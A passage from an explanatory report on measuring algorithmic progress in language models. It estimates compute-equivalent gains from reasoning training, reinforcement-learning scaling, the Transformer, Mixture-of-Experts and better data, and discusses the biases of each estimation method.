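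The results differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with an original model that already ran at a reduced temperature. If the gain is measured from the low-temperature score in the table above, Karan and Du's method recovers 61% of it on MATH500 instead of 87%. Newer models and different training probably explain the rest of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues then asked which parts of an answer the training had changed. At each step, they compared the original model's most likely token with the trained model's choice. They used the trained model's token where the two differed, at about 4% of positions, and the original model's everywhere else. This hybrid recovered 90.5% of the improvement on AIME.

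| Method (4-billion-parameter model) | AIME score | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 10.0% | 3,248 |
| Original model, most common of 16 answers | 16.7% | about 52,000 |
| Hybrid | 18.4% | 6,217 |
| Trained model, one answer | 19.3% | 6,504 |

The second row comes close to the missing entry in the Claude comparison. The original model used eight times as many tokens as the trained model, with no outside help in choosing an answer, and still scored lower. For this pair, extra tokens used for voting could not replace training. The result would be different if correct answers could be recognised perfectly. Four attempts by the original model would then solve about 21% of the problems, using only about twice as many tokens as one attempt by the trained model.

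The changed tokens mattered even though they were few. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain. But making it write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking its work, lowered its score. The benefit of checking came from when the trained model did it and what it wrote next.

The hybrid also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the original. Its lead is statistically significant over the trained model but not over the original, so Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created solutions the original model could never reach. Their results do suggest that the narrower range of problems the trained model solved in Yue and colleagues' experiments understates the value of what it learned.

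A compute-equivalent gain is the same whether training adds an ability or makes an existing one reliable, but the difference affects how far the gain can grow. If reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities the model already learned in pre-training, its benefit will eventually stop growing unless the starting model also improves.

### Returns to more reinforcement learning

OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 give some evidence on how quickly the benefit grows. On one AIME test, 100 times more test-time compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord calculates that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more. A chart for o3 fits this estimate: the score rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased about 10,000-fold.

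Reinforcement learning therefore has to grow by the square of the factor by which test-time compute would have to grow for the same gain. Ten times more reinforcement learning is equivalent to about 3.2 times more test-time compute. Using the conversion between test-time and training compute given earlier, that is equivalent to 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times more pre-training.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much reinforcement learning a model already has:

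| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pre-training compute | Increase in total training compute if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 15% | 2.2 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |

When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold adds 9% to total training compute and improves the model about as much as 2.2 times the pre-training compute would. At about 15%, a tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by about 2.2, matching the benefit. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5 for about the same improvement.

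The early gains took little compute largely because developers started from so little reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning compute for R1-Zero, an early DeepSeek reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Ord predicted in late 2025 that one or two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute would end the period of easy improvement. He thinks returns are poor partly because pre-training gives a model something to learn from at every token, while reinforcement learning may give it only a right-or-wrong signal at the end of a long answer.

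These estimates rest on a few charts from one company, and mostly on one kind of mathematics test. Some of the charts have no numbers on the compute axis. The exchange rate with pre-training is even rougher. The calculation also holds the training method fixed, but Khatri and colleagues show that the method matters a lot.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour is one GPU-hour) to study how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They describe a model's success rate R on held-out mathematics problems with the formula

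R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling that the model approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible improvement, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Their best method had a ceiling of 61%. As an invented example, suppose the model starts at 30% and B is 1. It reaches 45.5% at C_mid, 58.2% with ten times as much compute, and 60.7% with a hundred times as much, so the second tenfold increase adds only 2.5 points. Ord's straight lines are compatible with this because he takes them to be the middle of a longer S-shaped curve.

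The researchers fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. But the ceiling depended on the method. Calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so researchers who compare methods using little compute could choose the wrong one.

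The gain from reinforcement learning therefore has a limit for any given starting model, set of problems and method. Developers can raise that limit with better methods, harder problems or a stronger starting model.

### Does a larger model gain more?

The gain from reasoning training would be scale-dependent, as the Transformer's appears to be, if it were equivalent to a larger multiple of compute for a large model than for a small one.

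Khatri and colleagues found that a larger Mixture-of-Experts model reached a higher ceiling than their main 8-billion-parameter model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that the larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. That makes larger models better candidates for reinforcement learning, but it does not show that the compute-equivalent gain grows with scale, because a larger model usually starts with a higher score. If ten times as much pre-training compute triples the odds of a correct answer, and reasoning training also triples them at every model size, then larger models finish with higher scores, but the compute-equivalent gain is 10 at every size.

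Zhang and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters in the same way, so their results allow a small test of whether the gain from reasoning training grows with scale.

| Benchmark and model | Before | After | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, 4 billion | 10.3% | 19.8% | 2.2 times |
| AIME, 8 billion | 19.8% | 28.3% | 1.6 times |
| MATH-500, 4 billion | 71.1% | 84.4% | 2.2 times |
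| MATH-500, 8 billion | 76.0% | 89.3% | 2.6 times |

The larger model gained less on AIME but more on MATH-500. The same results give a rough compute-equivalent gain for the smaller model. On AIME, it matched the 8-billion-parameter model without reasoning training, so the gain was about 2 if both had seen the same amount of text in pre-training. On MATH-500, doubling the model's size multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only 1.3, and extending that trend gives a gain of about 9. Two sizes are far too few for a reliable curve, but the results depend strongly on the benchmark.

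The case for growth is stronger at the lower end of the scale, where reinforcement learning may hardly work at all. Forethought points out that a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. GRPO, for example, compares each answer's score with the average for the same question. If every answer is wrong, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

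Khatri and colleagues generated 16 answers per question. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would get at least one correct answer on 81% of such questions. That share falls to 15% if the model's success rate is 1%, and to 1.6% if its success rate is 0.1%. A model that is too weak would therefore use almost all its training compute on questions it learns nothing from. Easier questions can help, but Forethought also cites findings that small models vary their behaviour too little and stop improving at much lower levels.

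Small models also gained the least in the distillation experiments on Qwen models described earlier, where reasoning lowered the smallest model's score on general questions. This supports the idea that a model must reach a minimum size to benefit from reasoning, but it gives little evidence about whether the gain keeps growing, stays the same or shrinks above that size.

Forethought thinks it rather likely that the gain depends strongly on scale, but finds no conclusive evidence and no study that expresses the gain as a clean function of training compute. An experiment would be hard to design because reinforcement learning comes after data selection, pre-training and often an intermediate stage of training, and changing any of these could change the result. The main value of reinforcement learning may also be in helping a model with problems unlike those in training, and Forethought knows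 of no accepted public measure of this.

### Comparing models at equal spending

Giving both models the same compute per answer makes the comparison fairer, but the result then depends on the compute budget. On Ord's line for Mock AIME, reasoning training has an advantage of 4 points at the usual length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. At 30 times that length, the advantage would be 49 points if the older model could not use the extra tokens, and smaller if it could use them for voting or another method.

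When the models differ in size, the budget should be measured in compute rather than tokens. A model with ten times the pre-training compute and 3.2 times the parameters can generate about a third as many tokens with the same inference compute.

Another option is to fix the score and compare how many tokens each model uses to reach it, as Ord did for successive OpenAI models. o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same performance, and GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on a programming test and on GPQA Diamond. Later models can thus reach the same score with shorter answers, so some of the extra computation that long answers require is temporary.

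A full comparison would show each model's score at every level of compute per answer. The compute-equivalent gain would then depend on both the compute used to train the model and the compute used for each answer. It would be the factor by which the older method's training compute would have to increase to match the new method's score at the same compute per answer. The Claude results suggest that this gain changes a lot with the compute per answer, so a single number probably wouldn't describe it well.

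Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why spending per task has risen. Models now complete larger tasks, which would also take a person longer, and they may use more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second is a fall in efficiency. If a model costs ten times as much to run on a task that would take a person ten times as long, its cost relative to the person's has not changed.

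The choice of budget matters more for newer models. Forethought's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) distinguishes models that stop improving at about the length of the longest answers they practised in training from models that keep improving beyond that point. It calls this continued improvement "compute extrapolation" and judges that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 were capable of little of it.

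In one of its examples, Aghajohari and colleagues trained a small model in two ways on answers of up to about 24,000 tokens. In the standard version, the model could see all its earlier reasoning, and its score on AIME 2025 levelled off at about 30% near the training limit. In the other version, the model wrote in blocks and regularly lost all but its last few thousand tokens, so it had to carry forward what mattered. Its score reached about 35% at 128,000 tokens and was still rising. A comparison limited to short answers would have missed most of that difference.

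Forethought thinks that leading developers achieved something similar around the end of 2025, at least for some tasks, by having models summarise their own work and then continue. Its evidence is indirect, because the companies do not publish how much compute their models use per task in training. In one analysis it cites, Claude Opus 4.5 needed about 370 times more tokens to improve as much as a person does when given ten times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 needed about 46 times more, though both figures have wide margins of error.

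The tenfold estimate comes from early reasoning models, which probably gained little from answers longer than those they produced in training. An estimate based on 2026 models could be much higher when measured on long answers, even if the gain on short answers had not changed.

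## Why do different methods give different answers?

The estimates for the Transformer, Mixture-of-Experts and reasoning training come from controlled experiments, statistical analyses of published models and comparisons of benchmark scores. An experiment can isolate the effect of one change, but usually only in a small model. The other two methods cover models that use much more compute, but those models differ from one another in dozens of ways.

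### What each method can isolate

In an ablation, researchers remove or revert one component, retrain the model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach a target loss. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3. SwiGLU, a newer version of a function inside the feed-forward layers, gave a 1.17-fold gain over its predecessor. Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order, gave a 1.44-fold gain, and rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it gave a 1.87-fold gain.

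Such a test changes only one thing, so the cause of any gain is clear. But the gain may differ in a larger model or one with other components, and it depends on tuning. Gundlach and colleagues found that AdamW, the usual algorithm for adjusting a Transformer's parameters, was 1.67 times as efficient as the simpler SGD. They also cite a 2025 study in which well-chosen settings nearly closed that gap.

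Researchers who fit a regression to past models start from the overall improvement instead, and attribute to better methods whatever larger budgets do not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* likens this to total factor productivity, which economists calculate as the part of economic growth not explained by growth in labour and capital. The remainder also includes the effects of anything the researchers did not measure, such as better data.

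A regression can estimate a rate of progress for the whole field, but it can't easily separate the effect of better methods from that of larger budgets, because methods improved and budgets grew over the same years. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the scaling curve became steeper over time. These predicted unseen results almost as well as their preferred version, so they could not tell from the data whether the gains from better methods grew with compute.

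A simpler method is to take a fixed level of performance, find the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and draw a line through them. The result depends heavily on the chosen level. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, a threefold fall per year. The compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.67 months, a 250,000-fold fall per year. Old models can barely reach a high level however much compute they use, so almost all of the improvement there looks like better methods. The differences are smaller in language modelling, where Ho and colleagues found halving times of 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2 and 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM, another 2019 model.

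These lines often pass through only a handful of models. They can only slope downwards, because each model has to use less compute than the last, and a model whose compute has been underestimated is especially likely to be included. Differences between companies can also look like progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that were a trend, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year.

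The remaining method, which Ho and Berg used for reasoning training, is to read a gain off the benchmark curve of an older family of models. It can isolate one change if the two models being compared differ in nothing else. In another example, from Epoch AI's newsletter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. Reading the difference off the curve for non-reasoning GPT models gives an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year. Over the five years between the two models, that compounds to between about 30 and about 3,000 times, so the estimate has a hundredfold range even though the difference in scores is large.

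### Loss and benchmark scores

Most estimates for the Transformer and Mixture-of-Experts are based on loss, while the estimate for reasoning training is based on benchmark scores. They look directly comparable because all of them are expressed as multiples of training compute.

Gains measured by loss and gains measured by score would be comparable if a model's loss determined its scores. A method that reached a given loss with a tenth of the compute would then also reach the corresponding score with a tenth of the compute. The gain would be tenfold on either measure, even if scores rose slowly at first and quickly later.

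Models with the same loss can have different scores. The two large models that Tian and colleagues trained, for example, had nearly equal losses but very different scores on hard reasoning tasks. Reasoning training raises scores without any further pre-training. Suppose that a new architecture and a new post-training method each raise scores as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. Measured by pre-training loss, the architecture might also show a tenfold gain, but the post-training method would show none.

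Another difficulty is that each benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the maximum. To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness a, and fitted

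score = σ(a · (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is a sigmoid, as in Ho and Berg's calculation. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Individual scores follow an S-shaped curve, but capability on this scale rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

capability = k · ln C + b.

Here k measures the benefit of extra compute and b measures the quality of the methods. A rise in capability of Δ is therefore equivalent to using e^(Δ/k) times as much compute. The researchers estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. They found values of 0.18 for the original Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, averaging 0.168.

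These values allow a second look at reasoning training, using the published capabilities of two pairs of models that Ho and Berg compared.

| Pair | Rise in capability | Gain if k = 0.20 | Gain if k = 0.168 | Gain if k = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-high | 0.51 | 13 | 21 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (longest thinking) | 0.25 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 8 |

At the average slope, some results fall above Ho and Berg's tenfold estimate and others fall below it. They support a gain of roughly that size on a much wider set of tests, though the set still includes many mathematics and reasoning tasks. However, the slopes come from a different company's models, and the calculation attributes the effects of every other difference within each pair to reasoning training.

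### How fast do methods improve overall?

In a 2024 regression, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Pooling the ten versions of the formula that best predicted unseen results gives nearly the same central estimate but widens the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

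Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, while the compute used for training grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation. Their data do not directly show even a 10,000-fold gain, and the researchers doubt that today's methods would let a tiny model match a huge old one.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on an index of benchmarks, Scher drew a trend line through the models that reached it with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines, and about 30,000-fold on one of them. Scher's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of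 2 to 200.

Part of the difference comes from what Scher measured. The analysis includes post-training, which the 2024 regression leaves out. It also measures catch-up, or how quickly developers reach an existing level of ability with less compute. Developers who are catching up can train on the output of stronger models, and they already know that the level is attainable. A company trying to build the world's best model has neither advantage, so progress at the frontier may be slower.

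The choice of method can change the estimate a lot even when the data come from one collection, as the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues shows. In their main approach, they used the average slope of 0.168 and measured how quickly the quality term b rose among the leading models. It rose by 0.297 a year, equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The multiplier is 4 with the slope from Llama 2 and 20 with the slope from Llama 3.1.

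They then estimated the slope from all the models together, which gave only 2.7-fold a year. They consider that slope too steep because newer models had both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes some of the improvement from methods to compute. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gave 20-fold a year, and lines through the models that used the least compute gave a median of 10-fold.

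| Source | Method | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Regression on loss | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Slope from Llama families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Same study | Slope from all models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Same study | Regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Same study | Lines through the cheapest models | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 |
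| MIRI | Lines through the cheapest models | 16 (median) or about 60 | 2 to 200 around a best guess of 20 |

In the Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho, the lead author of both studies, gives a personal best guess of 10-fold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks several approaches are unlikely to all point to rapid progress by coincidence. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all these estimates rely on released models and can share the same biases.

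### Whitfill's selection-bias argument

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes one such bias. The 2024 regression assumes that methods improve smoothly with time and that everyone who trains a model in a given year has equally good ones. But some laboratories have better methods, and laboratories can test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much data and compute to use in a large run. The amount they use may therefore depend on how good their methods are, which the regression cannot measure.

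In an invented example, loss falls by 0.2 with each tenfold increase in effective data, which is the amount of data multiplied by the quality of the methods. Laboratory A has better methods but little data, while laboratory B makes up for weaker methods with a lot of data.

| | Data | Quality of methods (hidden) | Effective data | Loss in year 1 | Loss in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
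| Laboratory B | 100 | 1 | 100 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Each laboratory uses the same amount of data in both years, but better methods lower its loss by 0.1. A tenfold increase in data would lower the loss by twice as much, so the true gain is a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

A researcher who sees only the data and the losses will overestimate the gain. Laboratory B has 100 times as much data but a loss only 0.2 lower, so each tenfold increase in data appears to lower the loss by 0.1. The year's improvement of 0.1 then looks equivalent to a tenfold increase in data, and the researcher reports a gain of 10 instead of 3.2.

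The bias reverses if the laboratory with more data also has the better methods. If the quality figures were swapped, B would have 1,000 units of effective data and A would have 1. The difference in loss would be 0.6, so each tenfold increase in data would appear to lower the loss by 0.3. The same yearly improvement would then look like only a 2.2-fold gain.

Whitfill thinks either pattern is plausible. Companies with strong data teams may also be good at developing algorithms, but a company that is already ahead because of its methods has less reason to pay for a larger training run.

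One comparison suggests that the regression overstates progress. In experiments that hold the methods fixed, reducible loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.37, while the regression's exponent is about 0.04. The regression estimates the rate of progress by dividing the yearly improvement by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. The factor of nine applies to the exponential growth rate, so the yearly rise in data efficiency would shrink from about 2.5-fold, the figure implied by the regression's constants, to only about 10%.

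Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first estimate, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of models in their data. Most of those models used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where curves with quite different exponents have similar slopes. The experimental exponent is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues use 0.28, from an earlier fit, which would reduce the factor from nine to seven.

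Whitfill also simulated the problem, using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and assuming true progress of 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between the amount of data and the hidden quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ, but a moderate correlation can have a large effect on the estimate.

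In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". If correct, it would also affect the regression's estimate of 7.2 for the Transformer, which uses the same slopes to convert a lower loss into compute. Whitfill suggests experiments in which researchers assign compute or methods at random. Researchers could also look for an outside event that changed how much compute laboratories used but not how good their methods were.

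### Dividing the total among advances

Gundlach and colleagues avoided the selection problem by building a total from separate pieces, which they took from their experiments, calculations and published estimates. They extrapolated the total to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, and got a 3,360-fold gain over an LSTM.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
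| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-Experts and smaller refinements | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. A 3,360-fold gain is about 3.5 factors of ten, and the Transformer accounts for about 2.5 of them.

In the 2024 regression, the Transformer accounts for only about 20% of all progress, also in logarithms, because its estimated gain is smaller (7.2) and the estimated total is larger (22,000). The two totals differ by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this difference could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small innovations or an error in their extrapolated slopes.

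Their total also depends on scale, and could be as low as 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. That growth alone would have increased the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM every year. In a regression on dates, this growing advantage would look like a steady flow of new methods.

The second row of the table refers to a change in how developers divide a training budget. With a given amount of compute, they can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and data should grow about equally, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Later researchers traced the earlier advice to experiments on very small models, a count that left out some of each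 model's parameters, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from a scaling law that Hoffmann's team had fitted:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a developer following the older advice would train a model with about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens. The formula gives this model a reducible loss of 0.526. With the best division of compute, the developer would need only 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach the same loss, so the gain is a factor of 3.7.

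This gain grows with scale, although it does not come from a new exponent. The older advice was nearly right for small models but became worse as budgets grew. By the same calculation, the gain is about 1.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.9 at 10²¹ and 7.3 at 10²³.

The historical gain depends on whether developers followed the old advice. Google's largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters and about 780 billion training tokens, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With that budget, the old advice would have led to a model with more than 2 trillion parameters, and correcting the advice would have given a gain of about 26. PaLM's developers used more data than the old advice recommended, so the formula gives a gain of just under 4 for their actual model. Ho and colleagues separately calculated gains from 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 to 4 for models the size of PaLM.

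### Gains that do not multiply

Calculating a total gain from separate gains requires an assumption about how they combine. Most studies multiply them, so a twofold gain and a threefold gain make a sixfold one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by reverting four components of a modern Transformer, first separately and then together. Multiplying the separate results gave a combined gain of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33.

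They suggest an analogy with cars. A modern car with the engine of a Ford Model T might perform worse than the original Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't suit that engine. Testing every part this way would overstate what each one contributed. Similarly, a Transformer with one outdated component may do worse than an older design whose parts developers had tuned to work together.

For the whole change from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the gain predicted from the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The prediction was too high by a factor of about 2.7, almost exactly the same factor as for the smaller prediction. This match is not independent confirmation, because the larger prediction includes the same four components as the smaller one.

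The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers read the results. Curves fitted across many model sizes give the measured gains of 1.33 and 7.9, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. Based on the individual runs, the four components fall only modestly short of the predicted 3.55, but the shortfall for the whole change is larger. The experiments show that simple multiplication can fail, but they do not give a reliable correction factor.

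Advances used together can also produce a larger gain than the product of their separate gains. Ho suggests in the Epoch AI newsletter that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2. If so, part of the benefit of reasoning training depends on the earlier advances that made stronger models possible.

### Progress relative to what?

The rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with Mixture-of-Experts layers, each trained with more compute than the last. If Mixture-of-Experts always doubles efficiency, every model in the series has the same twofold gain over a dense Transformer, so the rate of progress is zero. The same models' gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year.

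The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as compute budgets rise, even without any new inventions. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the fitted curves for the two networks imply that this advantage grows by roughly 50% to 70% a year.

The rate of zero holds only if the gain from Mixture-of-Experts is constant. Under Tian and colleagues' formula, that gain grows slowly with compute, so progress relative to a dense Transformer would be about 15% a year, even with no new method.

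The three advances are hard to rank because their baselines differ. Researchers usually compared the Transformer with networks from around 2017, Mixture-of-Experts with dense Transformers that had been refined for years, and reasoning training with some of the best models of 2024.

### Sharing credit between advances

When advances depend on each other, the credit each gets depends on the order in which they arrive. Suppose a new architecture alone gives a tenfold gain, and reasoning training alone gives none because models with the old architecture are too weak to benefit from it. Together they give a hundredfold gain.

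| Order of adoption | Credit to the architecture | Credit to reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture first | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning training first | 100 | 1 |
| Average of the two orders | 32 | 3.2 |

The final model is the same whichever advance developers adopt first, but the gain attributed to each advance depends on the order. If they adopt the architecture first, each advance multiplies efficiency by ten, so the two look equally important. If they start with reasoning training, it appears useless, and the architecture appears to produce the entire hundredfold gain.

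The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, deals with this by averaging each contribution over all possible orders. Since the gains multiply, the average uses logarithms. The architecture contributes one factor of ten in one order and two in the other, for an average of 1.5, and 10^1.5 is about 32. Reasoning training contributes one factor of ten or none, for an average of 0.5, and 10^0.5 is about 3.2. The two results multiply to 100, which is the total gain. Ordinary averages, 55 and 5.5, would multiply to about 300.

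Averaging removes the dependence on order, but the result still depends on what researchers count as a separate advance. Suppose the new architecture consists of two parts that are useless without each other, and someone counts them separately. The average then covers three advances in six possible orders. Each part of the architecture gets credit for a gain of 6.8, and the credit for reasoning training falls from 3.2 to 2.2, although reasoning training works as before.

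The Shapley value also measures something different from what most people want to know about history. Developers adopted the Transformer before reasoning training, so the gain that reasoning training added to the models of 2024 is a real quantity, and Ho and Berg tried to measure it. The Shapley value averages over possible orders of adoption, including one that never happened, in which developers apply reasoning training to models with the old architecture.

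Two of the studies above used Shapley values to divide progress between broad causes. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute between 25% and 70% of the improvement to algorithms, depending on which models they compare. In language modelling, Ho and colleagues attribute 5% to 40% to algorithms and the rest to larger models and more data. For the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 Transformer, they attribute about 21% to algorithms and 79% to the increase in model size. These shares come from fitted regressions rather than experiments, so any bias in the estimated benefit of compute also biases the shares.

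Dividing credit this way among the Transformer, Mixture-of-Experts and reasoning training would require results for all eight combinations of the three at the same level of compute. Some of these results exist, such as those for the 2017 LSTM with Mixture-of-Experts layers, but at a much smaller scale than today's models. Developers have had little reason to produce others, such as results for a large LSTM with reasoning training, with and without Mixture-of-Experts.

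## How much of the measured progress comes from better data?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress include the effects of better training data. A direct comparison in small models found that data contributed more than architectures and training methods did. Developers of frontier models publish too little for outsiders to separate the effects of data from those of algorithms.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Anson Ho, writing in the Epoch AI newsletter, considers Millidge's argument the best case for that view. Millidge points out that Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2, yet performs far better. Over the same period, developers replaced mostly unfiltered web pages with filtered and synthetic text, much of it aimed at the tasks that benchmarks test. They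 also spent heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

Millidge based the argument on experience in the field and offered few measurements. The argument also implies that benchmarks exaggerate progress, since a model trained heavily on exam-style questions improves most on exams. The older Llama 2 may well be better at answering questions about obscure web forums, but nobody tests for that. Millidge suggested checking the claim by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute.

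### Old recipes on new text

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment much like the one Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public collection of text and one open model recipe, which includes the architecture, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters and the learning-rate schedule. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier selected from a scrape of the whole web.

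The researchers trained models at five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best division of compute between model size and data for each combination. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, because the models had learned from different text and their losses were not comparable. They converted the scores into compute-equivalent gains.

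| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

Compounding the yearly rate over six years gives the figure of 15. This is about a third of 44, the product of the two separate gains, and not much more than the gain from data alone.

This is surprising because the researchers also report that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They trained one model for each of 49 combinations of recipe and text collection, using 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per model. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each text collection explains 88% of the variance in the scores. But even if points add up at one compute budget, the compute gains may not multiply, because gaining an extra point can take much more compute at one level of performance than at another.

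The recipe figure is probably the less reliable of the two. The researchers searched for good learning rates at five combinations of model size and data, then used a fitted rule for the rest. For OLMo-2, they used its published settings for small models. They think the true uncertainty is larger than their error bars show. One later recipe, NeoX, did worse than GPT-2 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, even though it reached a lower loss on the same text.

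The data figure depends just as much on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on The Pile, a later collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse on these everyday English questions than models trained on OpenWebText. A programming test might have reversed that result. All the models also used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens, so the experiment could not measure any gains from better tokenizers or better handling of long documents.

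The researchers warn against concluding that model design mattered little. They think it contributed mainly by making larger training runs possible. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable, and memory or the connections between chips can limit it. Mixture-of-Experts, Flash Attention and better placement of normalisation layers all help with such problems. Even in these tiny runs, the researchers' version of the GPT-3 recipe was unstable on the Pile. A gain measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP captures little of the benefit of preventing failures that mostly happen in much larger runs.

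### Does data matter less in larger models?

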